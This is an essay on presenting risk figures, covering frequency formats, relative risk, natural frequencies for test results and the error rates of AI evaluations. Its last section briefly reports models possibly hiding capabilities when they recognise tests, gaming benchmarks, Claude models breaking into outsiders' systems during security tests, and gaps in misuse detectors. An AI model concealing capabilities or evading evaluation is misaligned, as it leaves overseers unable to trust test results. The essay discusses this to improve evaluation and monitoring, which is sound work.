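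Some people who warn about AI risk advise saying "1 in 5" instead of "20%", because they think percentages remind people of school mathematics and frequencies are easier to picture. This advice seems to be based on research on natural frequencies for test results, but that research doesn't apply to a lone "1 in 5" because it is not a full set of counts.

There is also no good evidence that frequencies are easier to read or remember in general. In the companion article on comprehension, Ancker and colleagues describe one highly credible study in which people found the right figure more often in a table of drug facts when it used percentages rather than rates per 1,000. Among less credible studies, one favoured rates, one favoured percentages and one found no difference. The main effect of changing "20%" to "1 in 5" is probably to make the risk look bigger. Axios did this, perhaps unintentionally,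 when it opened its story on the survey of 272 experts with a "one-in-five chance". Someone writing a neutral briefing should avoid that effect, though a campaigner may want it.

The 1-in-X format is also awkward for comparing risks, because the smaller risk has the larger number. The expert panel's figures become 1 in 333 by 2030 and 1 in 50 by 2050. Ancker and colleagues found that people calculate better with rates that share a denominator, which two different risks never do in this format. It is therefore reasonable to expect more mistakes, although this is an inference that the review did not establish.

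Decimal places cause a smaller problem. In one large study, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall got worse with each decimal place added, up to three. Decimal places may also make a risk seem larger. The AIRO dashboard's 12.3% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be better stated as 12%.

A writer also has to choose between stating the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. In four out of eight findings, a bad outcome seemed more likely when people read the chance of it happening than when they read the chance of it not happening. The other four showed no effect. A "99.7% chance of no catastrophe" may therefore sound safer than a 0.3% chance of one. Stating the chance of harm is the better default, if only because readers can compare it with other risk estimates.

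### Absolute and relative risk

An absolute risk is the size of a risk itself, and a relative risk is its ratio to another risk. The best-known example of the trouble a relative risk can cause came in October 1995, when Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein compared with older pills. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) gives the absolute risks as about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. A minister's answer in Parliament gave almost the same rates, about 15 and 30 cases per 100,000 women a year (Hansard, 1996).

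Officials had those estimates by 13 October. On 18 October they posted 190,000 letters about the pills, and they planned to tell the press the following afternoon, once doctors and pharmacists had received the information. They brought the announcement forward to noon because of inquiries from broadcasters, so some women must have heard the news before their doctors had read the letter.

Many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The Independent reported that the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women of childbearing age in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 in June 1996. The expected benefit of the warning was small by comparison. According to another minister's answer in Hansard (1995), following the committee's advice would prevent about two deaths and 100 to 150 clots a year across the UK. Pregnancy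 also causes clots, at a rate that the European Medicines Agency (2001) estimated at 60 per 100,000 pregnancies. A woman who gave up the newer pill and became pregnant therefore faced a higher risk of clots than if she had kept taking it.

Gigerenzer argues that the panic would not have happened if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. This is plausible but impossible to check, because an emergency announcement about a drug that healthy women take every day might have caused alarm in any format. Comparing abortion rates before and after the announcement cannot isolate the effect of the word "doubled". His explanation is more credible because professionals misread relative risks too. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand what it means for breast screening to cut the risk of death by 25%. Most of these thought that screening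 would save 250 women in every 1,000, when the best estimate was about one.

The relative figure was not false, however. The UK medicines regulator's *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014) still put the risk on the newer pills at 1.5 to 2 times the risk on the older ones. The absolute figures had at least tripled since 1995, to 9–12 cases per 10,000 women a year on the newer pills and 5–7 on the older ones. The regulator thought the rise was probably due to better diagnosis and reporting, and to increasing obesity. An absolute risk can go out of date while the ratio stays about the same, which is a good reason to report both and to date them.

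Forecasts of AI-related biological risk are easy to misunderstand in the same way. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

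That capability raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 3 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000, which is a fivefold increase in relative terms and 1.2 percentage points in absolute terms. The absolute figure sounds calmer, but an absolute risk should always be stated with the size of the harm. The pill's absolute risk was trivial because one more clot among 7,000 women is a small harm for a population. An extra 12 in 1,000 chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

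Relative figures also let an advocate choose among impressive numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% in that scenario, or 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Someone promoting those safeguards could truthfully claim that they cut the risk by two thirds, or that they remove about nine tenths of the increase due to AI. Readers can work out both figures if they are given all three risks, 0.3% without the increase, 1.25% with it and 0.4% with the safeguards.

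Readers may also mistake the "five times" for a measurement and conclude that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the test by April 2025. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey in which 77 forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though their definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The two groups may simply have disagreed, or people may expect a hypothetical capability to raise the risk more than one that already exists.

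The later survey accompanied a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Among those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. After seeing this result, forecasters lowered their median forecast to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what forecasters would think if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median forecast was then 0.7%, up from 0.3%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success only roughly doubled the forecast risk. A headline saying "AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed" could easily lead readers to think that an epidemic had also become five times as likely.

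### Denominators, periods and pictures

A document should use the same denominator throughout, because "3 in 1,000" and "15 in 1,000" are easier to compare and subtract than "3 in 1,000" and "3 in 200". Whether the size of the denominator changes how large a single risk seems is less clear. Four of the five findings that Ancker and colleagues list on perceived size showed no effect. However, two experiments suggest that people's feelings respond more to the numerator than to the denominator, in which case "3,000 in a million" would be more worrying than "3 in 1,000". A sensible denominator is the smallest power of ten that gives whole numbers.

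The time period can change a number more than any of these formats. If a yearly risk of 1.5% stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic in that time would be about 14%. Both figures are correct under that assumption, but the forecast covers only 2028, so the 14% relies on guesses about the other nine years. Turning a yearly chance into a waiting time is worse. In one finding, adding "1 case per 3,500 years" to a risk made it seem less threatening. Similarly, restating a 0.3% yearly chance as "once in 333 years" wrongly suggests that the danger is centuries away.

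Different periods can also create an apparent trend. The expert panel's estimate rises from 0.3% by 2030 to 2% by 2050, mostly because the second estimate covers a longer period. The first covers about four and a half years, and the second covers those years and the next twenty. The average risk is roughly 0.07% a year up to the end of 2030 and 0.09% a year after that, though the later figure is only approximate because it comes from subtracting one median from another.

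Compared with the number alone, a complete icon array, a grid that includes the unshaded symbols, either makes a risk seem smaller or makes no difference. Ancker and colleagues call the evidence for the reduction strong, but this seems overstated, since seven findings showed it and five did not. Adding a grid to a figure such as "4 in 100" does not change how large or worrying the risk seems, though it does seem to reduce the exaggeration caused by a 1-in-X figure.

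Icon arrays are popular, but they help understanding in fewer ways than that popularity suggests. People remember a risk better when the icons are human figures rather than blocks, but there is better evidence for using bar charts labelled with the numbers when people need to do calculations.

Foreground-only arrays leave out the unshaded symbols, so a reader sees four figures but not the other 96. Five highly credible findings showed that such pictures, including bar charts that don't show the whole, make a risk seem larger than complete pictures do. Five less credible findings showed no difference. A poster for the 2% forecast that showed only 20 red figures would probably make the risk seem larger, so it should show all 1,000 figures.

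### Rewriting 0.3% and 2%

The table applies these choices to the expert panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

| Form | By 2030 | By 2050 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, using the climate lexicon of Ho and colleagues | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Hides the difference |
| Percentage | 0.3% | 2% | Needs a decimal place |
| 1 in X | 1 in 333 | 1 in 50 | Tends to exaggerate, and the larger number is the smaller risk |
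| Relative risk | Not applicable | Nearly 7 times the risk by 2030 | Doesn't say how large either risk is |
| Common denominator | 3 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | Suggests a group that someone has counted |

The last row uses whole numbers, so readers can easily subtract to see that the longer period adds 17 in 1,000. If the medical findings carry over, this format should not make the risk seem larger or smaller than the percentages do.

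More seriously, a frequency can mislead readers about a one-off event. "20 in 1,000 women" means that about 20 women will have the condition and 980 will not, so a health service can plan for 20 patients. But there is only one world, and the catastrophe will either happen or not. A hurried reader could also take "20 in 1,000" as the share of people who will die. That would be about 160 million people worldwide, whereas the forecast is a small chance of more than 800 million deaths.

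Expected deaths can similarly mislead by making a rare catastrophe sound like a steady toll, such as that of road accidents. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which it describes as equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The most likely outcome in any year is no deaths from such an attack, with a small chance of an epidemic that kills about 1.4 million people on average (the additional expected deaths divided by the added probability).

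One way to keep the common denominator without implying a population is to write "chances in 1,000" and never "people" or "cases". The writer should also mention that the later figure includes the earlier one, so that nobody adds them together:

> In mid-2026, the median expert on a forecasting panel put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 3 in 1,000 by 2030 and 20 in 1,000 by 2050, with the second figure including the first. These figures are not based on a record of past cases.

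Plain percentages work just as well for technical readers and are less likely to suggest a count. The rewrite is most useful for general readers who have to compare the two dates, and it is worth checking with a few of them that "chances" prevents the misreading.

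## Using natural frequencies to explain what a test result means

A test result is harder to explain than a single risk because its meaning depends on both how good the test is and how common the condition is. If a test detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people, nearly all its positive results can still be wrong when very few of the people tested are infected. Someone who hears those two percentages will probably assume that a positive result is right.

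### The Robert Koch Institute's example

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, published a worked example for rapid COVID-19 antigen tests in *Testergebnisse richtig einordnen* ("Interpreting test results correctly"). Lein, Leuker and colleagues (2020) imagined giving a test to 10,000 members of the general population and to 10,000 people with symptoms. For both groups, they assumed that the test would detect 80% of infected people (a sensitivity of 80%) and give a false positive to 2% of uninfected people (a specificity of 98%).

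They supposed that 5 of 10,000 people in the general population were infected. The test flags 4 of them, but it also flags about 200 of the 9,995 who are not infected. Only 4 of the about 204 positive results are correct, so the positive predictive value is 2%. They then supposed that 1,000 of 10,000 people with symptoms were infected. The test flags 800 of these and 180 of the other 9,000, so the positive predictive value is 81.6%. The test is the same in both groups, so the difference in predictive value comes entirely from the base rate.

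Base-rate neglect means judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Doctors do it too. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, describe a breast-screening problem that David Eddy reported on in 1982. The base rate of cancer was 1%, the test detected 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer tested positive, so a woman with a positive result had a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Of 100 physicians, 95 put that chance between 70% and 80%. Eddy thought they had confused the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive with the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

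The German figure of 2% is close to a worst case. Lein and colleagues put infections in the general population at 5 to 500 in 10,000 people, depending on the state of the outbreak, and used the lowest value. With 500 infections, 68% of positive results would be correct. They also cite a review that found specificities between 98.8% and 99.9%. At 99.9%, the test would wrongly flag about 10 people, so even with 5 infections, 4 of 14 positive results would be correct.

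Sensitivity matters much less here. Manufacturers claimed 90% to 98%, but the researchers used 80% because about a fifth of samples from infected people contain no virus, for example after a badly taken swab. Using 98% would raise the predictive value only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

The meaning of a negative result also depends on how common the virus is in the group tested. In the general population, 9,795 of the 9,796 negative results are correct, but 9,995 of the 10,000 people were free of the virus before testing, so a negative result adds little information. Among people with symptoms, 2.2% of those who test negative are infected.

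### Bayes' theorem and the frequency tree

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to a positive test, it gives the predictive value:

```
                      P(H) × P(D | H)
P(H | D) = ─────────────────────────────────────────
           P(H) × P(D | H) + P(not H) × P(D | not H)
```

H is the hypothesis that the person is infected, D is the positive result, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is therefore the base rate, P(D | H) the sensitivity and P(D | not H) the false-alarm rate. For the general population in the German example, the sum is:

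```
   0.0005 × 0.80
─────────────────────────────── ≈ 0.02
0.0005 × 0.80 + 0.9995 × 0.02
```

A frequency tree does the same sum with natural frequencies, splitting the group first by condition and then by test result:

```
10,000 people tested
├── 5 infected
│   ├── 4 test positive
│   └── 1 tests negative
└── 9,995 not infected
    ├── about 200 test positive
    └── about 9,795 test negative
```

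Readers only have to add the two groups that test positive, which gives 204 people, and see what share of them are infected. This is easier because whoever drew the tree has already multiplied each rate by the size of the group it applies to.

Simply replacing percentages with "X in 100" does not have this advantage. Suppose a leaflet says that 80 in 100 infected people test positive and that 2 in 100 uninfected people do. Each figure refers to a separate group of 100, so neither reflects how common the infection is. Someone who compares 80 with 2 will conclude that a positive result is almost certainly right, as they would from 80% and 2%. In the tree, the figures to compare are 4 and 200. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues therefore do not count a lone "1 of 10" as a natural frequency.

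Loose use of the term "natural frequencies" has caused confusion even in medical journals. Gigerenzer (2011) discusses two publications from the same year. A review concluded that people understand natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article reported that natural frequencies are not the best format for a treatment's benefits and harms. Gigerenzer attributes the contradiction to different definitions, not conflicting data. A treatment's benefit is usually a difference between two risks, and comparing them does not require the calculation that natural frequencies simplify.

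### Two explanations for the effect

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who introduced the term, think natural frequencies suit the human mind because people evolved to learn from events they could count, such as how often a rustle in the grass meant danger, whereas probabilities are a recent invention. A review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, repeats their comparison of the mind to a pocket calculator that works with Arabic numerals. The calculator fails if someone enters Roman numerals because the input is in the wrong format, not because it can't calculate.

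The rival explanation is that natural frequencies show how the sets nest. Readers can see that the 4 people who test positive are among the 5 who are infected, who are among the 10,000. If so, anything that shows the sets as clearly should also help, including a good diagram of probabilities.

Much of the evidence that Fenwick and colleagues review favours the nested-sets explanation. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues trained students with diagrams, using frequencies for some students and chances for others. After training, between 64% and 74% of answers were correct, and the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. More realistic symbols in the diagrams had no detectable benefit either, although they should help if the mind is adapted to counting real objects. In another study, advanced medical students used tree diagrams that displayed every number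 they needed. They solved 80% of the problems stated in natural frequencies and 73% of those stated in probabilities, a much smaller gap than researchers usually find without diagrams.

In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer describe another test, based on differences between people. People who habitually stop and reflect should have little advantage with natural frequencies if the mind processes counts automatically, but should do better if the format works by helping people to analyse sets. Fenwick and colleagues report that reflection and working memory predict success with natural frequencies. Defenders of the evolutionary explanation reply that people with these strengths may be better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind, which is possible but makes the theory harder to test.

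In the experiments in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, letting participants handle cards that showed the information in the problem improved their reasoning with both probabilities and natural frequencies. Neither the visibility of the sets nor the countable layout of the cards fully explained the improvement.

The two explanations also overlap, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage say their theory included the set structure from the start. The dispute makes little practical difference to a writer, because a frequency tree shows both the counts and the sets. But it suggests that a writer who must use percentages, perhaps because a regulator requires them, can get some of the benefit by adding a clear diagram.

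### How much natural frequencies help

In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to estimate the predictive values of four diagnostic tests. The physicians got 10% of their estimates right when the information came as probabilities and 46% right when it came as natural frequencies.

One of the problems concerned a test for hidden blood in the stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. The base rate was 0.3%, the sensitivity 50% and the false-alarm rate 3%, so about 1 in 20 people with a positive result had cancer. Physicians who saw these percentages gave answers from 1% to 99%, and only 1 of the 24 came close to the right answer. Of the 24 who saw natural frequencies, 16 gave the right answer. This popular example makes the format look more effective than it was overall, because the 67% success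 rate was well above the average for the four tests.

The best overall estimate is more modest, and comes from a 2017 meta-analysis in which Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the results of studies from 35 articles. On average, about 4% of participants found the right answer with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Visual aids such as diagrams raised these figures to 26% and 47%. Adding a visual aid to probabilities therefore helped about as much as switching to natural frequencies, and doing both helped most.

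The participants most like policymakers were probably those in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015). The researchers gave business problems to 259 management students and 181 executives, many of whom were directors or vice-presidents. In one problem, they had to work out how likely a faulty item was to have come from a particular supplier. Overall, 19.7% of answers were right when the problems used percentages and 38.8% when they used natural frequencies. Among the executives alone, the figures were 26.6% and 36.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

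In the same study, natural frequencies produced more right answers but did not make the wrong ones more accurate. Wrong answers missed by an average of 24.5 percentage points with percentages and 26.3 with natural frequencies. Previous teaching didn't seem to help. Of the 91 students asked about Bayes' theorem, 63 had heard of it, but only 11 could write it down. Neither group did significantly better on the problems than the other students, although a sample of 91 could easily miss a small benefit.

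### Two tests in a row

Natural frequencies work less well when a second test follows the first, as it often does in cancer screening. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared natural frequencies with odds and likelihood ratios. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Each of the 329 medical and psychology students in the study tried both formats, in random order.

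In the problem, a virus infects 10 in 1,000 people, so the odds of infection are 10 to 990. The test has a likelihood ratio of about 8, so one positive result raises the odds to 80 to 990 and a second raises them to 640 to 990. Students using natural frequencies learned that 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others test positive, so 8 of the 103 people with one positive result are infected. For the second test, they had to turn "8 of 10" and "95 of 990" back into rates and apply these to the 8 and the 95, which gives about 6 infected people among the 15 who test positive twice.

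For a single test, 36.2% of students found the correct answer with natural frequencies, compared with 21.6% with odds. For two tests, students did better with odds, with 10.6% answering correctly compared with 4.9% with natural frequencies. Of the 119 students who solved the single-test problem with natural frequencies, only 12 also solved the second step.

Switching to odds is not a good solution, because about nine in ten students still failed and most found odds harder to understand. A writer can instead do the second step for readers by adding another level to the tree. Suppose the 204 people who tested positive in the German example take a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent. About 3 of the 4 infected people and 4 of the 200 others would test positive again, so about 3 in 7 people with two positive results would be infected. If the same fault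 can cause false positives on both tests, however, the second positive result is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

### Training people to build the tree

Another approach is to teach people to turn percentages into natural frequencies themselves. According to Fenwick and colleagues, early studies found large and lasting benefits. In one, medical students attended a one-hour tutorial, and two months later 47% of those taught to use frequencies solved a problem, compared with 16% of those taught the formula.

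A newer trial was less encouraging. In *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to watch a 15-minute video about either frequency trees or the formula. Immediately afterwards, accuracy was 87% in the tree group and 86% in the formula group. A month later it had fallen to 72% and 68%, neither significantly better than before the training.

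The tree did have an advantage among students who had never studied the subject. After a month, those who had learned the tree scored 75%, and those who had learned the formula scored 59%. This is a subgroup result, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The trial may also have understated the general value of frequencies, because the formula video used a table of counts to explain where the formula comes from. The students were also unusually good at the start, answering 69% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Most readers of a briefing will not watch a training video, so the writer has to draw the tree for them.

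### Who still gets it wrong

Even with natural frequencies, three quarters of participants in the meta-analysis failed. Some of them had trouble with numbers in general. Fenwick and colleagues report that people with better numeracy did better in both formats, and that many with poor numeracy failed even with natural frequencies. A briefing writer cannot assume that natural frequencies will mainly help the people who find arithmetic hardest.

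Natural frequencies can also fail when people convert them back into probabilities out of habit. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants did this and so lost the benefit. The risk is probably greater with technical readers, who learned to calculate with percentages at school and university.

The text around the numbers also matters. In one study that Fenwick and colleagues describe, rewording a problem without adding pictures raised accuracy from about 5% to over 40%. In another, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% when the problem explained that harmless cysts can cause false positives on a mammogram. Later studies found that such explanations of false positives sometimes made errors smaller but did not reliably lead people to the right answer.

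### The dispute over scoring

The strongest criticism comes from Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results*. They re-examined a study in which about half of a sample of the general public, including older people and people with poor numeracy, had succeeded with natural frequencies. The right answer to both problems in that study was about 1%, but the original researchers accepted any answer below 5% because they wanted to know whether people's estimates were good enough for making decisions.

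This rule also accepts a common mistake. In a problem about screening for Down syndrome, 15 of 10,000 fetuses had the condition, and 12 of the 811 positive results were correct. Someone who repeats the base rate, "15 out of 10,000", ignores the test result but still scores as correct. When Pighin and colleagues repeated the study with 160 Americans online, about 60% succeeded with natural frequencies under the loose rule, compared with about 15% with percentages. The figures were 2% and 0% under a strict rule. Allowing answers within a tenth of the right one made little difference.

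The result of their second experiment is more troubling because it does not depend on people giving exact answers. The prenatal test in this experiment was much more accurate. Of 25 positive results, 15 were correct, so a positive result meant a 60% chance of Down syndrome. Only 20% of the people who received natural frequencies put the chance above 50%, compared with 71% of those who received percentages. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was again to repeat the base rate, which would lead a parent to think the chance was 15 in 10,000.

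McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2018) replied in *Natural Frequencies Do Foster Public Understanding of Medical Tests* that the claim that natural frequencies could hinder informed decisions relies on a single task and a crude scoring criterion. They also pointed to more than twenty years of research in favour of the format. The objection has some force. The most common mistake in the percentage group was to subtract the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity, which gives nearly 100% for such an accurate test. That answer is also badly wrong, but it falls on the same side of 50% as the correct one.

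Pighin and colleagues are nevertheless right that the loose rule exaggerated how well people understood the result. Their experiments also suggest that the format can change which mistake people make. People given percentages often mistake the test's sensitivity for the answer and are too alarmed by a positive result, while some people given natural frequencies repeat the base rate and are too reassured. Readers left to do the calculation themselves may therefore misjudge the result in either format.

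### Confident mistakes

Wrong answers would do less harm if people knew they were guessing. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical students eight diagnostic problems with all the information in percentages. After each answer, participants rated their certainty from 0 to 4. The researchers scored the rating as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, so a negative average meant that confidence in wrong answers outweighed confidence in right ones.

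Almost the same share of physicians (70%) as students (73%) had a negative average score. The hardest problem was about a PCR test for COVID-19, a laboratory test that doctors use to confirm a rapid test. 93% of all participants answered it wrong, including all 11 junior doctors. Specialists and senior physicians scored better overall than junior doctors, but about half of them also had a negative average.

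The sample was small, and a negative average does not mean that every wrong answer was confident. The researchers also didn't include a group that was given the results as natural frequencies, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have reduced misplaced confidence. But the study suggests that asking an expert reader "is that clear?" is a poor check, because someone who has misread a result may sincerely say yes.

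### State the answer, then show the tree

Nearly all these experiments measure whether people can calculate a predictive value. Patients and ministers rarely need to, because the writer can calculate it for them. The most reliable approach is therefore to **state the predictive value outright and use the tree to justify it**.

A tree diagram is not enough without a sentence stating the predictive value. The advanced medical students who worked from diagrams containing every number still chose the wrong number in a fifth of the natural-frequency problems. But the sentence alone may not convince people who have heard that the test is 98% specific and expect a positive result to be almost certainly correct. The tree shows them where the 200 false alarms come from. No study here compares a stated predictive value with and without a tree, so using both is a reasonable inference from the evidence.

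The explanation should also give the assumed base rate and show what happens if it is wrong. This is especially important when nobody has measured the base rate, as with most AI evaluations. For the German antigen test, it might read:

> A positive result from this test is usually a false alarm when few people have the virus. If 10,000 people take the test and 5 of them are infected, about 204 will test positive, but only 4 of them will have the virus. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 2% chance of being infected and should take a PCR test to confirm the result. If 500 in 10,000 people were infected instead, about two thirds of the positive results would be correct.

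## Reporting the false alarms and misses of an AI evaluation

The German antigen test was easy to explain because researchers had estimated its error rates and had a plausible range for the number of infections. An AI evaluator can do the same arithmetic but usually has to guess some of the inputs. A hypothetical example is the easiest way to see how much those guesses matter.

### Two invented examples

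Suppose a developer runs a misuse detector over 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 90 of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

```
1,000,000 conversations (invented figures)
├── 100 harmful
│   ├── 90 flagged
│   └── 10 missed
└── 999,900 harmless
    ├── 9,999 flagged
    └── 989,901 not flagged
```

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations are harmful, or about 9 in every 1,000. The statement that the detector "flagged more than 10,000 conversations" is true, but it would probably lead readers to imagine a hundred times as much misuse as there was. The claim that the detector is "99% accurate" is also true but no more helpful, because software that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same conversations.

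As with the antigen test, false alarms affect the predictive value much more than misses do. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. The developer could also pass the flags to a slower, more careful check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million. It looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so a flag did not mean that a break-in was suspected. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. Anyone who publishes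 the number of flags should say what triggered them and how many turned out to be real incidents.

A sensitivity of 90% applies only to the material that the detector scans, and the same investigation shows how a search can leave material out. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. The company discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Detectors can also have gaps in time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier (software that screens for harmful content) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

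In the other invented example, 20 of 100 AI models have a dangerous capability. The evaluation detects 80% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The last column shows the same evaluation when 60 of the models have the capability.

| Invented figures for 100 models | 20 have the capability | 60 have the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capable and flagged | 16 | 48 |
| Capable but cleared | 4 | 12 |
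| Not capable but flagged | 8 | 4 |
| Not capable and cleared | 72 | 36 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 4 of 76 (5%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 16 of 24 (67%) | 48 of 52 (92%) |

A pass therefore reassures less as models improve, while a flag becomes more credible. The test is equally informative in both columns. A pass divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 4.5 in each, but those odds start much higher in the second. A developer that repeats "the model passed our evaluation" with each release could be giving weaker reassurance every time.

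This example treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks. Real capabilities come in degrees, and a model far above the threshold should be easier to detect than one just over it. Sensitivity might therefore rise as models improve, which would offset some of the loss. It might also fall, if better models are better at recognising tests.

### Why evaluators rarely know these rates

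Evaluators have no confirmed cases of dangerous capability to check a test against. For biological capabilities, the closest substitute is a trial in which people attempt laboratory work with and without AI. These trials are slow and expensive, and their results can differ from those of cheaper tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. (The study calls this "4.16 times more accurate", but that appears to be a ratio of odds, because 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%.) But AI made no significant difference in the laboratory trial of 153 novices that led forecasters to lower their estimate of epidemic risk. The computer tasks may have raised a false alarm, or the trial may have missed a real effect.

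Sometimes the standard of comparison is itself only a prediction. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 language models to design toxin-like proteins and ran the answers through specialised screening software. The best language model they tried as a judge caught 17.5% of the sequences the software had flagged. The researchers stress that a flag does not establish that the protein could be made or would harm anyone. The 17.5% therefore measures how far two computer methods agree, and the judge's true sensitivity could be higher or lower.

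Evaluators also have few models from which to estimate a test's error rates. If a test caught 8 out of 10 models known to be dangerous, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Even this range assumes that the ten models are independent cases, which is doubtful when several come from the same developer and share much of their training.

A rate may be out of date by the time anyone has measured it, because the base rate and the usefulness of the tests both change with each generation of models. The blogger notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had "saturated", meaning models now score too highly for the results to distinguish between them.

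Weak elicitation makes a test less sensitive by an unknown amount. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, although images can help with laboratory problems. But participants who used AI more did not do better, so encouraging more use might not have changed the result. Such a trial measures the model and its users' skill together, and a more practised group could do better with the same model.

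Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that hides a capability during tests makes the results look better, so evaluators cannot discover the problem from the scores alone. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, in tests of whether AI systems might undermine human control, it is also hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game the benchmarks.

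### Reporting a range of assumed rates

An evaluator who doesn't know the error rates can still work out what a result would mean under several plausible assumptions. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10% and gives the share of cleared models that would have the dangerous capability.

| Share of all models with the capability | If the test detects 95% | If it detects 80% | If it detects 50% |
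|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 60% | 8% | 25% | 45% |

The answers range from 0.3% to 45%, but the table is still useful because a minister can see from it what the disagreement is about. Someone who thinks few models have the capability can accept a mediocre test, while someone who thinks most have it should want a very sensitive one. Reporting a single figure would hide this, and reporting only that "the model passed" would hide even more.

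The false-alarm rate has little effect on what a pass means. Doubling it to 20% changes the middle figure in the table from 5% to 6%. Its effect on what a flag means is much larger. If 20% of models have the capability and the test detects 80% of them, 80% of flags are correct at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only half at a rate of 20%. Reports should therefore concentrate on misses when a model passes and on false alarms when it is flagged.

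The evaluator should explain where each assumption came from, because the range is not a confidence interval and the truth may lie outside it. Testers can narrow the range by planting cases. They train a model to have a capability and conceal it, then ask colleagues who don't know which model it is to run the evaluation. This measures the evaluation's sensitivity to planted cases. Real cases may be harder to find, so the result is best treated as optimistic unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

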